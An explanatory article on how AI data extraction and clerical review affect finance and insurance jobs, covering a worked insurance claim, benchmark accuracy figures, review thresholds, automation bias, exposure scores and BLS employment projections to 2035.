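# How AI Automation of Data Extraction and Clerical Review Affects Jobs in Finance and Insurance

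## What is clerical document work, and what does partial automation of it mean?

Clerical document work is the reading, copying and checking of records that has to happen before a bank lends, an insurer pays a claim or an auditor signs off a set of accounts. Most of it is data extraction or clerical review. Data extraction means finding specific facts in a document, such as an amount or a policy number, and entering them in a structured record. Clerical review means checking records or documents against each other, or against a rule, and flagging discrepancies. Some people spend nearly all their working time on these tasks, while others, such as underwriters and accountants, do them as part of reaching a judgement.

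Software has done parts of this work for decades. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do parts that older software could not. The people who did those parts may lose their jobs, or they may keep them and work with faster tools. Which happens depends largely on the details of the work, and handling a single insurance claim involves most of them.

### One claim, from arrival to payment

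Suppose a pipe bursts in a kitchen. The homeowner emails her insurer a claim form, some photographs, a plumber's invoice for $300 and a builder's estimate for $4,200. (This is an invented case, but the steps are ordinary ones.)

A clerk first sorts the claim by opening the email, identifying each attachment, finding the right policy and opening a claim file. The clerk then extracts the data by typing the policy number, the date of the leak, its cause, the address and the two amounts into the claims system. Finally, the clerk checks those facts against the policy. This includes checking whether the policy was in force on the day of the leak and whether the address on the plumber's invoice matches the insured address. The clerk also checks whether the policy covers a sudden burst but excludes a slow leak, as many home policies do, and how large the deductible is, which is the part of the loss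 the homeowner pays.

If the plumber forgot to date the invoice, the clerk has to phone or write, wait, and pick the file up again when the answer comes. This work is easy to overlook if one thinks of the job as typing. *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, a page in the US Department of Labor's O*NET OnLine database of occupations, lists contacting policyholders for missing information as one of the job's tasks. Of the clerks who answered its survey, 83 percent said they use the telephone every day.

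Someone other than the clerk usually decides the claim. According to *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, an adjuster inspects the damage, interviews the claimant and writes a report. An examiner reviews the report and approves the claim, and the adjuster then negotiates a settlement with the policyholder. If the insurer suspects fraud, an investigator takes the file. For a $4,500 kitchen claim, the insurer may well use the photographs instead of sending an adjuster.

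In the last step, posting, the clerk calculates the amount due (for example, $4,500 minus a $1,000 deductible), records it in the file and sends the claim for payment.

Only some of this work is matching. A computer can check whether the policy was in force on a given date once the dates are in the system, because that question has one answer. Deciding whether a stain in a photograph comes from a sudden burst or from six months of dripping takes judgement, and older software could not interpret such a photograph.

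### The same steps in an invoice, a loan file and an audit

Clerks in accounts payable, the office that pays an organisation's bills, do much the same with an invoice. Their central check is the three-way match, in which they compare the invoice with the purchase order and with the receiving document that records what arrived. The match is meant to stop state agencies from overspending or paying for items they never received, according to *Three-way match*, a glossary entry from the Washington Office of Financial Management.

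Processing invoices requires attention to small details. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), which advises local governments, recommends a fixed rule for punctuation in invoice numbers because most software uses that field to look for duplicate payments. If a clerk enters the same bill once as INV-42 and again as INV42, the software may miss the duplicate. The Office also suggests entering invoices in batches and comparing the totals. It warns that invoices with discrepancies often become overdue and take up a lot of staff time, because clerks have to follow up with other departments or the vendor. Software that reads invoices saves typing, but clerks still have to do this follow-up.

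Loan processors interview applicants and others to get and verify the personal and financial information needed for a loan application, and they prepare the documents for the appraiser and the closing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Clerks*. In practice, they sort payslips, bank statements and tax returns, pull out income and debts, compare the application with the payslips, and ask about large unexplained deposits. A loan officer then makes or recommends the lending decision.

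In an audit, the auditor tests whether another company's clerks processed their documents correctly. Reading everything would usually cost too much, so auditors take a sample. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that regulates audits of US listed companies, gives an example in which the auditor selects every twentieth item from a set of 1,000, for a sample of 50. For each item, a junior auditor might find the supporting invoice, compare it with the ledger and redo the arithmetic. If the sample contains $3,000 of overstatements, the auditor divides that by the fraction sampled (50/1,000, or 0.05) to project an overstatement of $60,000 across the whole set. The auditor then compares this with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong.

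When a supporting document is missing, the auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if that item were wrong. If it would, the auditor has to consider other ways to get the evidence. The auditor also has to ask why the document is missing, since the reason may bear on the risk of fraud.

### Who does this work

Data entry keyers do the work closest to pure extraction. They read source documents such as cancelled cheques and bills, key the contents into fields and compare the entries with the source. In the survey behind O*NET OnLine's *Data Entry Keyers*, 85 percent said they make repetitive motions continually or almost continually, compared with 46 percent of claims clerks.

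Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks post transactions and reconcile records. They held about 1.5 million US jobs in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* that auditing clerks may fix small errors themselves but typically pass major discrepancies to senior staff. This practice of passing on difficult cases is much older than the automation of routine ones.

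Claims clerks and loan processors extract and check data, but they also spend a good deal of time talking to people. Claims adjusters and underwriters spend more of their time making decisions. Underwriters decide whether to insure someone and on what terms, and they already do much of this work with software. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Underwriters*, they enter an applicant's details into a program and review its recommendation, and in simple lines such as car insurance they rely on the automated result.

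Accountants prepare financial statements or audit those prepared by others. Junior auditors, in their first years at an audit firm, do much of the document testing. US occupational statistics count them in the same category as the partners they work for, so the total for "accountants and auditors" can stay stable even when junior hiring falls.

### Three generations of tools

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text that a computer can search and copy, but it does not interpret the text. For example, it can read "4,200.00" on a builder's estimate, but it does not identify the number as a price or show whose price it is. Poor scans and unusual typefaces cause errors, which carry over into every later step.

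Rule-based process automation adds instructions for what to do with the text. A programmer writes a template for a known form ("the total is the number to the right of the word Total") and a script, often called a software robot, that repeats a clerk's keystrokes. The script opens the email, copies the total into the payment screen, and posts it if it matches the purchase order or sends it to a person if it doesn't. This is fast and consistent while the form stays the same. But small changes in layout, field order or formatting could break the rules, as *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (2025) describes, and someone then had to repair them. Because every supplier designs its own invoice, many repairs were needed. Machine learning systems that learned patterns from labelled examples helped only partly. Gómez and Sánchez (2026),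 in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, cite one whose precision fell from about 92 percent on layouts it had trained on to 67 percent on new ones.

Language models don't need a template to extract data. Gómez and Sánchez gave two of them the text of 2,400 synthetic Spanish electricity invoices in six layouts, along with instructions and a list of fields to fill. Each field was identified by a description instead of by its position on the page, as it would be in a template. For example, the descriptions distinguished the customer's name as printed on the letter from the name in the contract, which can differ within one invoice. Because the model uses the meaning of the surrounding words, it can match "amount due", "please remit" and "the repair came to" to the same field. These systems can therefore process documents with no fixed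 layout, such as a claimant's email, a doctor's letter or an adjuster's notes. Newer models also take the page image directly, which avoids passing on OCR errors (*Invoice Information Extraction*, 2025).

Layout still matters, though. It was the main source of difficulty for the models that Gómez and Sánchez tested, although those models are now old. Language models can also return a plausible value that appears nowhere on the page, an error that templates rarely make. The older tools remain useful where a form never changes, so a firm may well use all three together.

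Language models can also do more than extract data. In *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their ability to summarise unstructured documents to speed up automation that was already under way in many office jobs. It also expects AI to estimate initial payouts from photographs of damage, a part of the deciding step that adjusters have traditionally done.

### Tasks and jobs

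Partial automation means that a machine does some of a job's tasks and people do the rest. In the claims office, software might sort the email, fill in the fields, and check dates and limits. If the claim passes these checks, the software sends it for payment without a person handling it. The share of cases completed this way is called the straight-through rate. If the plumber's invoice has no date, the claim becomes an exception, a case the system cannot settle and passes to a person.

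In a hypothetical claims office, ten clerks each work 40 hours a week and together handle 1,000 claims, so the average claim takes 24 minutes. Software saves eight minutes of reading and typing per claim but adds two minutes of checking its output. A claim now takes 18 minutes, and the 1,000 claims need 300 hours of work a week instead of 400.

Task displacement means that a task has moved from people to a machine, whether or not anyone loses a job. Job displacement means that fewer people work in an occupation or firm than would have without the technology. Nobody can observe how many would have worked there without it. If an insurer with ten clerks would have grown to twelve but stays at ten because of new software, the software has displaced two jobs, even though nobody was dismissed. If the insurer instead shrinks to eight because it lost a big client, the software has displaced no jobs,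 even if the insurer started using it that same month.

The insurer has 100 hours a week to spend or save, and it can mix any of these uses:

| Use of the time | In the claims office | Where it shows up | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | The insurer dismisses two clerks | Layoff notices (if the cut is large), payroll records | Job adverts |
| Attrition (shrinking by not replacing people who leave) | Two clerks retire and nobody takes their place | Payroll records, slowly | Layoff notices |
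| Fewer new hires | The insurer cancels its next intake of trainees | Job adverts, payroll records that include age | Layoff notices |
| Less outsourcing | The insurer ends a contract with an outside processing firm | The contractor's payroll, perhaps in another country | The insurer's own headcount |
| More output | The same ten clerks handle 1,333 claims | Company accounts, claims per employee | Headcount |
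| Better quality | Clerks check more claims, or answer sooner | Error rates, complaints, waiting times | Headcount and pay |
| New tasks | Clerks follow up suspicious claims | Surveys of workers, the wording of job adverts | Occupation totals, if the job title stays the same |

Auditing has a ready-made outlet for better quality. The PCAOB's case for sampling rests on the cost and time of examining everything, and PCAOB's *AS 1105* gives effective automation of a procedure as one situation in which an auditor might test every item. An audit firm could therefore spend its saved hours on all 1,000 invoices where it used to test 50, and its headcount need not move at all. (Testing everything does not guarantee finding everything, since an auditor can look straight at a wrong document and miss the error.)

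Payroll records, which come from tax authorities or from companies that run payroll for others, are probably the most useful single source on jobs. They track headcount monthly or quarterly, but they often omit why a worker left, so a layoff and a resignation can look the same. Household surveys record how people without work lost their jobs, but they reach too few people in any one occupation to detect a small change among, say, loan processors. Company announcements of job cuts give a reason, but the company chooses it, and investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing that the company hired too many people. Experiments that time clerks with and without software measure task displacement well, but they don't show what the employer does next.

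AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. It doesn't measure any of the seven uses, because it leaves out how employers respond. Official projections assume a response. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics label each shift they expect in an occupation's share of jobs as, for example, a "productivity change", "sourcing change" or "demand change". Claims adjusters, underwriters and loan officers all get the productivity label, which means that fewer people can do the same work.

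None of these sources shows what would have happened without the software, so researchers have to estimate it. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If insurers that bought the software cut clerical jobs by 6 percent while similar insurers without it cut theirs by 4 percent, the estimated effect of the software is a cut of two percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

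## How accurately do AI systems extract and check data, and what is left for people?

The clerks in the claims office example saved eight minutes of reading and typing per claim and spent two minutes checking the software's output. Both figures depend on the software's accuracy, which varies a lot by task. The best systems of 2026 copy facts from ordinary business documents with error rates of a few percent, but they are much less reliable at deciding what those facts mean for the claim or the company's books.

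### Extracting the facts

The broadest recent test of extraction comes from LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including fund holdings, invoices, home-sale closing statements and healthcare payment records, each with a list of fields to fill. The score, value F1, is a kind of average of the share of expected values a system found and the share of its returned values that were right. LlamaIndex's own product scored highest, at 95.6 percent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 93.6 percent with the model GPT-5.5, and the two were practically level on finance documents. The LlamaIndex product cost about 8 cents a page and Codex about 28.

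The test deserves some suspicion because the vendor's own product won, although the company has published the data and scoring code so competitors can rerun it. The tests were run in June and July, before the current models came out. Nobody gave the same documents to human keyers, so the test can't show whether 95.6 percent is better or worse than a clerk would score.

The systems had the most trouble with long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, scored 87.9 percent on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9 percent on those over fifty. It mostly read the values correctly but stopped early, dropping whole records. Missing records are harder to spot than a data-entry clerk's mistyped digit, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. On tables of more than a thousand rows, every model that had to answer in a single pass scored below 10 percent, while the two best specialised products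 stayed above 95 percent. On dense forms, the typical mistake was inventing a value for a box that the customer had left blank.

There is little evidence on how accurately AI extracts data from insurance claims. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports a small test on claims. The best of five models got 77.5 percent of fields right, and no model got more than 40 percent of claims entirely right. Those were mostly 2025 models, so the figures are better read as a lower bound for current models. The same applies to a result in *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela, 2026), where no model tested produced valid output for a financial reporting form with 369 fields.

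### Why 98 percent per field is not enough

A claim is ready to pay only if every field that matters is right. Suppose a claim has 20 such fields and the system gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If an error in one field doesn't change the chance of an error in another, all 20 will be right in about 67 percent of claims (0.98^20), and the other third will contain at least one error.

| Accuracy per field | Fully right with 5 fields | Fully right with 20 fields | Fully right with 100 fields |
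|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real errors are not quite independent, because one bad scan can spoil six fields at once. The same number of errors therefore falls in fewer documents, and more documents are error-free than the formula predicts.

The difference seems to be small for good models. In another test in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, each model had to report seven facts about a data table, such as its number of rows and its largest value. GPT-5 got 95.6 percent of the facts right. If its errors were independent, it would be expected to get all seven facts right for 73 percent of tables, and it did so for 76 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the predicted and actual figures were both 77 percent. The gap was larger for GPT-4.1 mini, the second-weakest model, which got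 all seven right for 45 percent of tables, compared with a predicted 36 percent. The formula is a decent guide, though its predictions are slightly low.

Not every field deserves the same worry, of course. A misspelt street name rarely changes a payment, while a wrong deductible always does.

### Bookkeeping and professional work

Putting each transaction in the right account is the most repetitive part of bookkeeping, and one test compares AI with people at it. Digits, which sells accounting software, gave 2,000 transactions from four businesses to frontier models and to outsourced accountants, and had independent accountants score the results. *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that five models did better than the outsourced accountants. The best of the five got 81 percent right, or 87 percent with extra tools and instructions, and Digits' own product got 97.8 percent.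 The outsourced accountants must therefore have scored below 81 percent, which is not a high bar. Digits also ran the test itself, and vendors' products usually come first in their own tests.

Closing the books at the end of a month is harder. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), accounting experts built ten fictional companies, each with its own ledger, spreadsheets and PDFs, and wrote 160 tasks such as reconciling an account or posting a batch of supplier bills. Each task has about 14 yes-or-no criteria. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of them. By mid-November Gemini 4 Argon had reached 71.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 70.4 percent, according to *APEX Benchmarks*, a page from Mercor, the company that runs the test. Mercor has also cut the set to 100 tasks, so some of the gain may come from the change of questions.

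Models that meet most of the criteria still rarely complete a task in full. In July no model completed more than 2.6 percent of the tasks perfectly on all eight attempts, and 58 percent of the tasks were never fully solved by any model. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best current models still fully complete only a small share on the first try. The scores are low partly because Mercor kept tasks that earlier models had done badly on. The human reference is the expert's own answer, which scores 100 percent by construction, so the test doesn't compare models with an average staff accountant.

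Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 failures by the three best models and found that 59 to 79 percent of each model's failures were errors in reasoning. None involved misuse of a software tool. In one case, Claude Fable 5 had the right documents but treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, supports the same conclusion. Among the strongest agents, 85 percent of wrong attempts came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, and only 13 percent from faulty construction or delivery. Some agents' spreadsheets paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52 and 47 percent respectively, so progress has reduced construction and delivery errors faster than errors of judgement. This is a problem for reviewers,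 because construction and delivery errors are easier to see.

Each of Mercor's companies is shown at a single month end, but in real bookkeeping mistakes carry over, so a wrong closing balance in March becomes a wrong opening balance in April. AccountingBench, a 2025 test from the company Penrose, included this problem by having models close a real software company's books and comparing the results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes how the models of the time failed. Those models are now several generations old, so their failure is weak evidence about how today's models would keep a year of books.

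OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, the best-known comparison of AI models with people on professional work in general. It uses real tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's output with a professional's. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of these comparisons, but the launch tables for a later model, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, list no GDPval score. In Mercor's own scoring of newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3 percent on the public tasks and 75.8 percent on a version with 132 new ones. The new tasks may be harder, the models may have benefited from the old ones being public, or both.

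GDPval also covers only 44 occupations, under 5 percent of those in the United States (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, 2026), and only five of its 220 public tasks are for accountants and auditors. Scores are lower on work closer to a bank's back office. The best model on Mercor's page, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 59.8 percent on τ³-Banking, where an agent has to handle customer requests such as disputed payments by following about 700 linked policy documents.

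### How thresholds, queues and samples divide the work

A firm can't simply trust software that is right 95 percent of the time, and it saves little by redoing all the software's work. It needs a way to tell good output from bad without reading all of it.

Typically, the system attaches a confidence score to each value it extracts. The score may come from the model's own probabilities, or from running the extraction twice and comparing the answers. Fixed rules then check the values independently of the model. For example, an invoice fails if its lines don't add up to its total, however high its confidence scores are.

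Next, the firm sets a threshold. If every field that matters scores above it and every rule holds, the claim goes straight to payment. If a single field falls short, the whole claim goes to the exception queue, where a clerk compares the proposed values with the document, corrects any errors, and phones the plumber if the invoice still has no date. Finally, someone checks a random sample of the claims that went straight to payment, since nobody has reviewed them.

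Where to set the threshold is a business decision. If a system misreads 50 of 1,000 claims, a strict threshold might let 500 claims through without review, 2 of them wrong, while a looser one might let 800 through, 15 of them wrong. The looser threshold saves clerks from checking 300 claims but lets through 13 more wrong payments, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what a wrong payment costs.

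None of this helps with an error that has a high score. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, describes one. Kimi K3, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had to look up when the contracts of three employees in a fraud investigation ended and file an alert listing those that expired before a certain date. The agent retrieved all three dates and recovered when the ticket system rejected one of its entries, but its fluent, confident answer was wrong. Only a comparison with the database would have revealed the mistake.

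Sample checks are meant to catch errors like that, but the samples need to be larger than people tend to expect. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is no higher than *p* takes about 3/*p* checks in a row with no errors, or 300 for 1 percent and 3,000 for 0.1 percent.

The error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile depends on the stakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates this cut-off with a simple model in which the chance of spotting an error rises quickly during the first minutes of checking and then levels off. The cut-off is the average time needed to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed error and the time needed to fix a caught one. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600, the cut-off is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. A firm would need 352 checks with no errors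 to show that its system's error rate was that low.

In this model, as long as the error rate is above the cut-off, a sensible reviewer responds to better software by checking less, so the work gets faster but the share of items still wrong after review stays the same. With the numbers above, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each item if a tenth of them are wrong and under a minute if a hundredth are. Making values quicker to check, for instance by linking each one to its place on the page, does make the work more accurate.

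### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All of this assumes that the person who opens a case notices what is wrong with it. People often accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Reviewers also seem likely to leave errors uncorrected in exception queues where approving a value takes one click and changing it takes six.

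How often people follow wrong AI advice varies a good deal with who is reviewing. In an identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public dropped their own answer for wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at the US military academy West Point. The task didn't measure how often people overlook something the AI left out, which is the error that matters most with long schedules.

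Both experiments gave participants tasks that were not part of their jobs, which may well exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts doing familiar work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. An experienced claims clerk probably catches more mistakes than an online volunteer paid by the task. But a clerk who approves 300 near-perfect claims a day has little practice at finding mistakes, and these studies can't show whether experience makes up for that.

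The study closest to clerical review is more encouraging. In US courts, staff check whether a creditor's papers meet the legal requirements before a judge rules against a debtor who never replied. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), some reviewers had an AI assistant that cited the passage behind each of its answers. They were 6.0 percent more accurate than reviewers without it and spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement. The time savings were not statistically significant for two of the requirements, including whether the papers prove that the debt passed properly from one owner to the next. In accounting, a Stanford survey of 277 accountants, cited by Benchek and colleagues, also found that AI improved the quality of accountants' work.

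The citations may account for much of the benefit here, and extraction software is still bad at producing them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best system gave a correct value together with the right page 84.9 percent of the time, on a measure like the one for accuracy, but it identified the right spot on the page only 46.4 percent of the time. General-purpose models and coding agents returned no locations by default. A reviewer who knows only that a figure is on page 12 has to find it among similar figures there, and may be tempted to skip the search.

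Reviewers may also check less when told that the software is accurate. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, which checked AI-written briefs against company filings. A reviewer given an error rate ten times too low checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. People may react less strongly, though in a real office a vendor's accuracy claim plays much the same role as the stated error rate.

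Checking takes up much of the time that the software saves. According to OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, frontier models work roughly 100 times faster than experts. But with GPT-5, the work was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed the output and redone what failed, according to Lijo's account of the GDPval paper. GPT-5 is an old model now, and a model that failed less often would leave less to redo. But even if GPT-5 had never failed, the time needed to review every output would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

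### A thousand claims

A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 claims, each of which takes a clerk 12 minutes by hand. It installs a system that completes 700 of them. The other 300 go to the exception queue and take 15 minutes each because they are harder. Clerks also check one in ten of the completed claims, taking 6 minutes on each.

| Work | Claims | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 1,000 | 12 | 200 |
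| Exceptions | 300 | 15 | 75 |
| Sample checks | 70 | 6 | 7 |
| Total with the system | | | 82 |

Labour falls 59 percent, from 200 hours to 82, although the system completed 70 percent of the claims. The straight-through rate is 63 percent, since clerks also looked at 70 of those 700 claims. Most of the gap between 70 and 59 percent arises because the system completed the easier claims, which took less time to begin with. If the 300 hard claims always needed 15 minutes each, they took 75 of the original 200 hours, and the 700 easy ones took 125, or just under 11 minutes each. Automating all the easy claims could therefore save at most 62.5 percent of the labour. The sample checks account for the other 3.5 points.

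If all 70 checked claims turn out clean, the insurer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 4 percent of the 700 completed claims, or 28 claims, are wrong. If that risk is too high, it can check all 700, which takes 70 hours and reduces the saving to 27.5 percent. The decision about how much to check can therefore affect the clerks' hours more than the next improvement in the software.

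Errors that get through also take time to fix. Suppose 14 of the 700 claims go out with errors a clerk would have avoided. The sample would catch one or two of them. If each of the rest takes two hours to sort out once the policyholder complains, that adds about 25 hours and reduces the real saving to about 46 percent. The complaints desk may well do that work, in which case the claims office would still report a 59 percent saving.

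## Which jobs are most exposed, and what do official projections say?

In its latest ten-year projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the United States will have a quarter fewer data entry keyers in 2035 than in 2025 (*Occupations with the largest job declines*). It also projects that bookkeeping clerks and claims adjusters will lose between 5 and 6 percent of their jobs, while accountants and auditors will gain 5 percent. AI is only one of the reasons for these changes, so researchers who want to look at AI alone use exposure scores.

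### Rating a job task by task

Many exposure scores come from raters who answer one question about each task listed in the O*NET database. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Both GPT-4 and human specialists in language models rated the tasks. An occupation's score is roughly the average of its task ratings.

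A job's exposure score depends heavily on how much other software the raters assume. A chatbot can summarize a claimant's letter that someone pastes in, but getting the facts into the claims system takes software built around the model. Eloundou and colleagues publish three versions of the score, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains. One counts only the tasks that a model speeds up unaided, one adds the tasks that need extra software at half weight, and one adds them at full weight.

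Suppose a clerk has ten equally weighted tasks. A model alone could halve the time on three of them, a model with extra software could do so on four more, and neither would help with the last three, such as phoning a plumber about a missing date. The clerk's exposure score is 0.3 if the four tasks that need extra software are left out, 0.5 if they count for half, and 0.7 if they count in full. In a claims office, the two higher scores become relevant only once someone has built the software and the insurer has bought it.

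The halving rule also measures time savings only roughly. A task cut from ten minutes to six scores nothing, while one cut to five minutes scores the same as one cut to five seconds. The average isn't weighted by the hours each task takes, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that AI could save half the clerk's week.

Different rules give the same job different scores. CareerFitter's *Claims Adjuster, Appraiser, Examiner, or Investigator*, a page on a careers website, quotes an Eloundou score of 0.52 for claims adjusters, compared with a median of 0.36 across 923 jobs. It also quotes the 2025 index of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, which scores them at 0.45, in the second of its four exposure grades. CareerFitter's own method classes 20 of the adjuster's 28 O*NET tasks as mainly records, administration or physical work that robots could do, giving a "replaceable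 share" of 71 percent. This rule is cruder and addresses a different question, replacement within about ten years, so I wouldn't put much weight on the result.

### Measuring what people use AI for

Ratings describe what a model could do, while the Anthropic Economic Index uses records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, to study what people ask it to do. Anthropic's researchers match conversations to O*NET tasks, so a request to reconcile two lists of payments counts towards the jobs that include reconciling payments.

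Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic turned this into a score called observed exposure. They include only work-related use, and they count a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that AI could speed up. Tasks that people mostly hand over to Claude get more weight than tasks they mostly work on with it. The data include requests that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically. This matters for finance and insurance because an insurer extracting data from thousands of claims is unlikely to do it through a chat window.

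Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft similarly matched conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to broader work activities. They accounted for how often the model succeeded and whether it covered at least a moderate part of the activity.

Neither company observes whether the person asking works in the occupation. If a restaurant owner asks Claude to sort her expenses into accounts, that can raise the exposure score for bookkeeping clerks even though no clerk was involved, although she may have stopped paying a clerk to do this work. Neither data set includes documents that a bank processes with another company's model. The investment firm Apollo (2026), which used the Anthropic data in a paper on the US labour market, regards the scores as a conservative lower bound on adoption. It also found that published estimates disagree most about the jobs with the highest average exposure,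 so the rankings are least certain near the top.

### The official classification of 2026

In August 2026 the Bureau published its own classification, which combines five existing measures. Three are theoretical: the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, a version in which Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the same scheme, and an older measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans, based on survey respondents' judgments of whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. The other two are the Anthropic and Microsoft measures of use.

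The five scores have different scales, so the Bureau converts each one to a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two ranks based on use. An occupation that ranks at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 on the theoretical measures and 0.70 and 0.40 on the usage measures gets the pair 0.80 and 0.55. A clustering algorithm then sorts all 831 occupations by their pairs into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Some measures don't cover every occupation, so the Bureau filled in 211 of the 4,155 values with predictions.

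Because the classification uses ranks, "very high" means high compared with other jobs. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation at once, the classification would stay the same. The "very high" category covers 206 occupations according to the trade publication TechInformed, about a quarter of the total.

The Bureau warns that the categories do not distinguish automation, where AI does a task in someone's place, from augmentation, where AI helps them do it. A clerk whose software reads and posts claims by itself could fall into the same category as an underwriter who uses a chatbot to summarise medical files but still makes every decision. Anthropic's extra weight for delegated tasks captures some of the difference, but most of that information is lost once the Bureau ranks the scores and combines them with four other measures.

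The five measures also treat tasks as independent, which they often aren't in clerical work, where one unanswered phone call can hold up a whole claim. The theoretical measures reflect AI as of mid-2023 at the latest, before most of the systems whose accuracy matters today. New ratings would surely be higher, though it is less clear how much the order of occupations would change.

The top category includes customer service representatives and web developers. The Bureau expects employment to fall by 5 percent for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers, according to TechInformed.

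### The projections for 2025 to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) came out on the same day as the classification. These are its figures for jobs with a lot of document work, together with tellers, whose work is mostly at the counter:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% |
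| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | 134,300 | −15.9% |
| Tellers | 339,200 | 294,500 | −13.2% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 376,100 | 355,500 | −5.5% |
| Insurance underwriters | 125,600 | 120,800 | −4% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 239,100 | 234,700 | −1.9% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,595,200 | 1,674,600 | +5.0% |
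| All occupations | 170,280,800 | 176,198,500 | +3.5% |

Employment of credit analysts, who assess whether borrowers can repay, is also projected to decline, according to O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*, which gives no percentage. Two editions earlier, the Bureau had projected a 3.9 percent decline. The Bureau reasons that producing a credit rating consists largely of combining financial information into one score, which AI does well.

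Office and administrative support as a whole loses 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group.

The declines in the table are not all effects of AI. Tellers have one of the steepest, but AI is not among the reasons given in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, which lists mobile cheque deposits, branch closures, video kiosks and more capable cash machines. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects a mix of AI, machine learning, data capture on mobile devices and OCR to replace the work of data entry keyers. In the previous edition, the Bureau attributed the decline in underwriters to automated underwriting systems.

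The Bureau refers to AI more explicitly in its outlook for claims adjusters, where it expects AI to draft payout estimates from photographs, including those that insurers' drones already take. More floods and fires, however, would create some extra work for adjusters.

Claims clerks, who do more of the data extraction, are projected to lose a smaller share of their jobs than the adjusters who make the decisions. This is a little surprising, because AI systems copy facts more reliably than they judge them. The clerks' telephone work may partly explain the difference.

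### How the Bureau allows for AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each industry and then the share of that industry's jobs that each occupation will hold. It accounts for AI mainly by adjusting those shares, and it doesn't use exposure scores. In a hypothetical example, insurers employ 1,000,000 people, and 10 percent of them are adjusters. If the industry grows by 3 percent and the adjusters' share falls to 9.3 percent, the number of adjusters falls from 100,000 to about 95,800.

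According to its account of the previous edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study when deciding which shares to change. Staff then considered how AI might change each occupation. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists research articles and expert interviews among its sources. Staff adjust a share if the evidence for a lasting change is convincing, and otherwise keep the historical trend.

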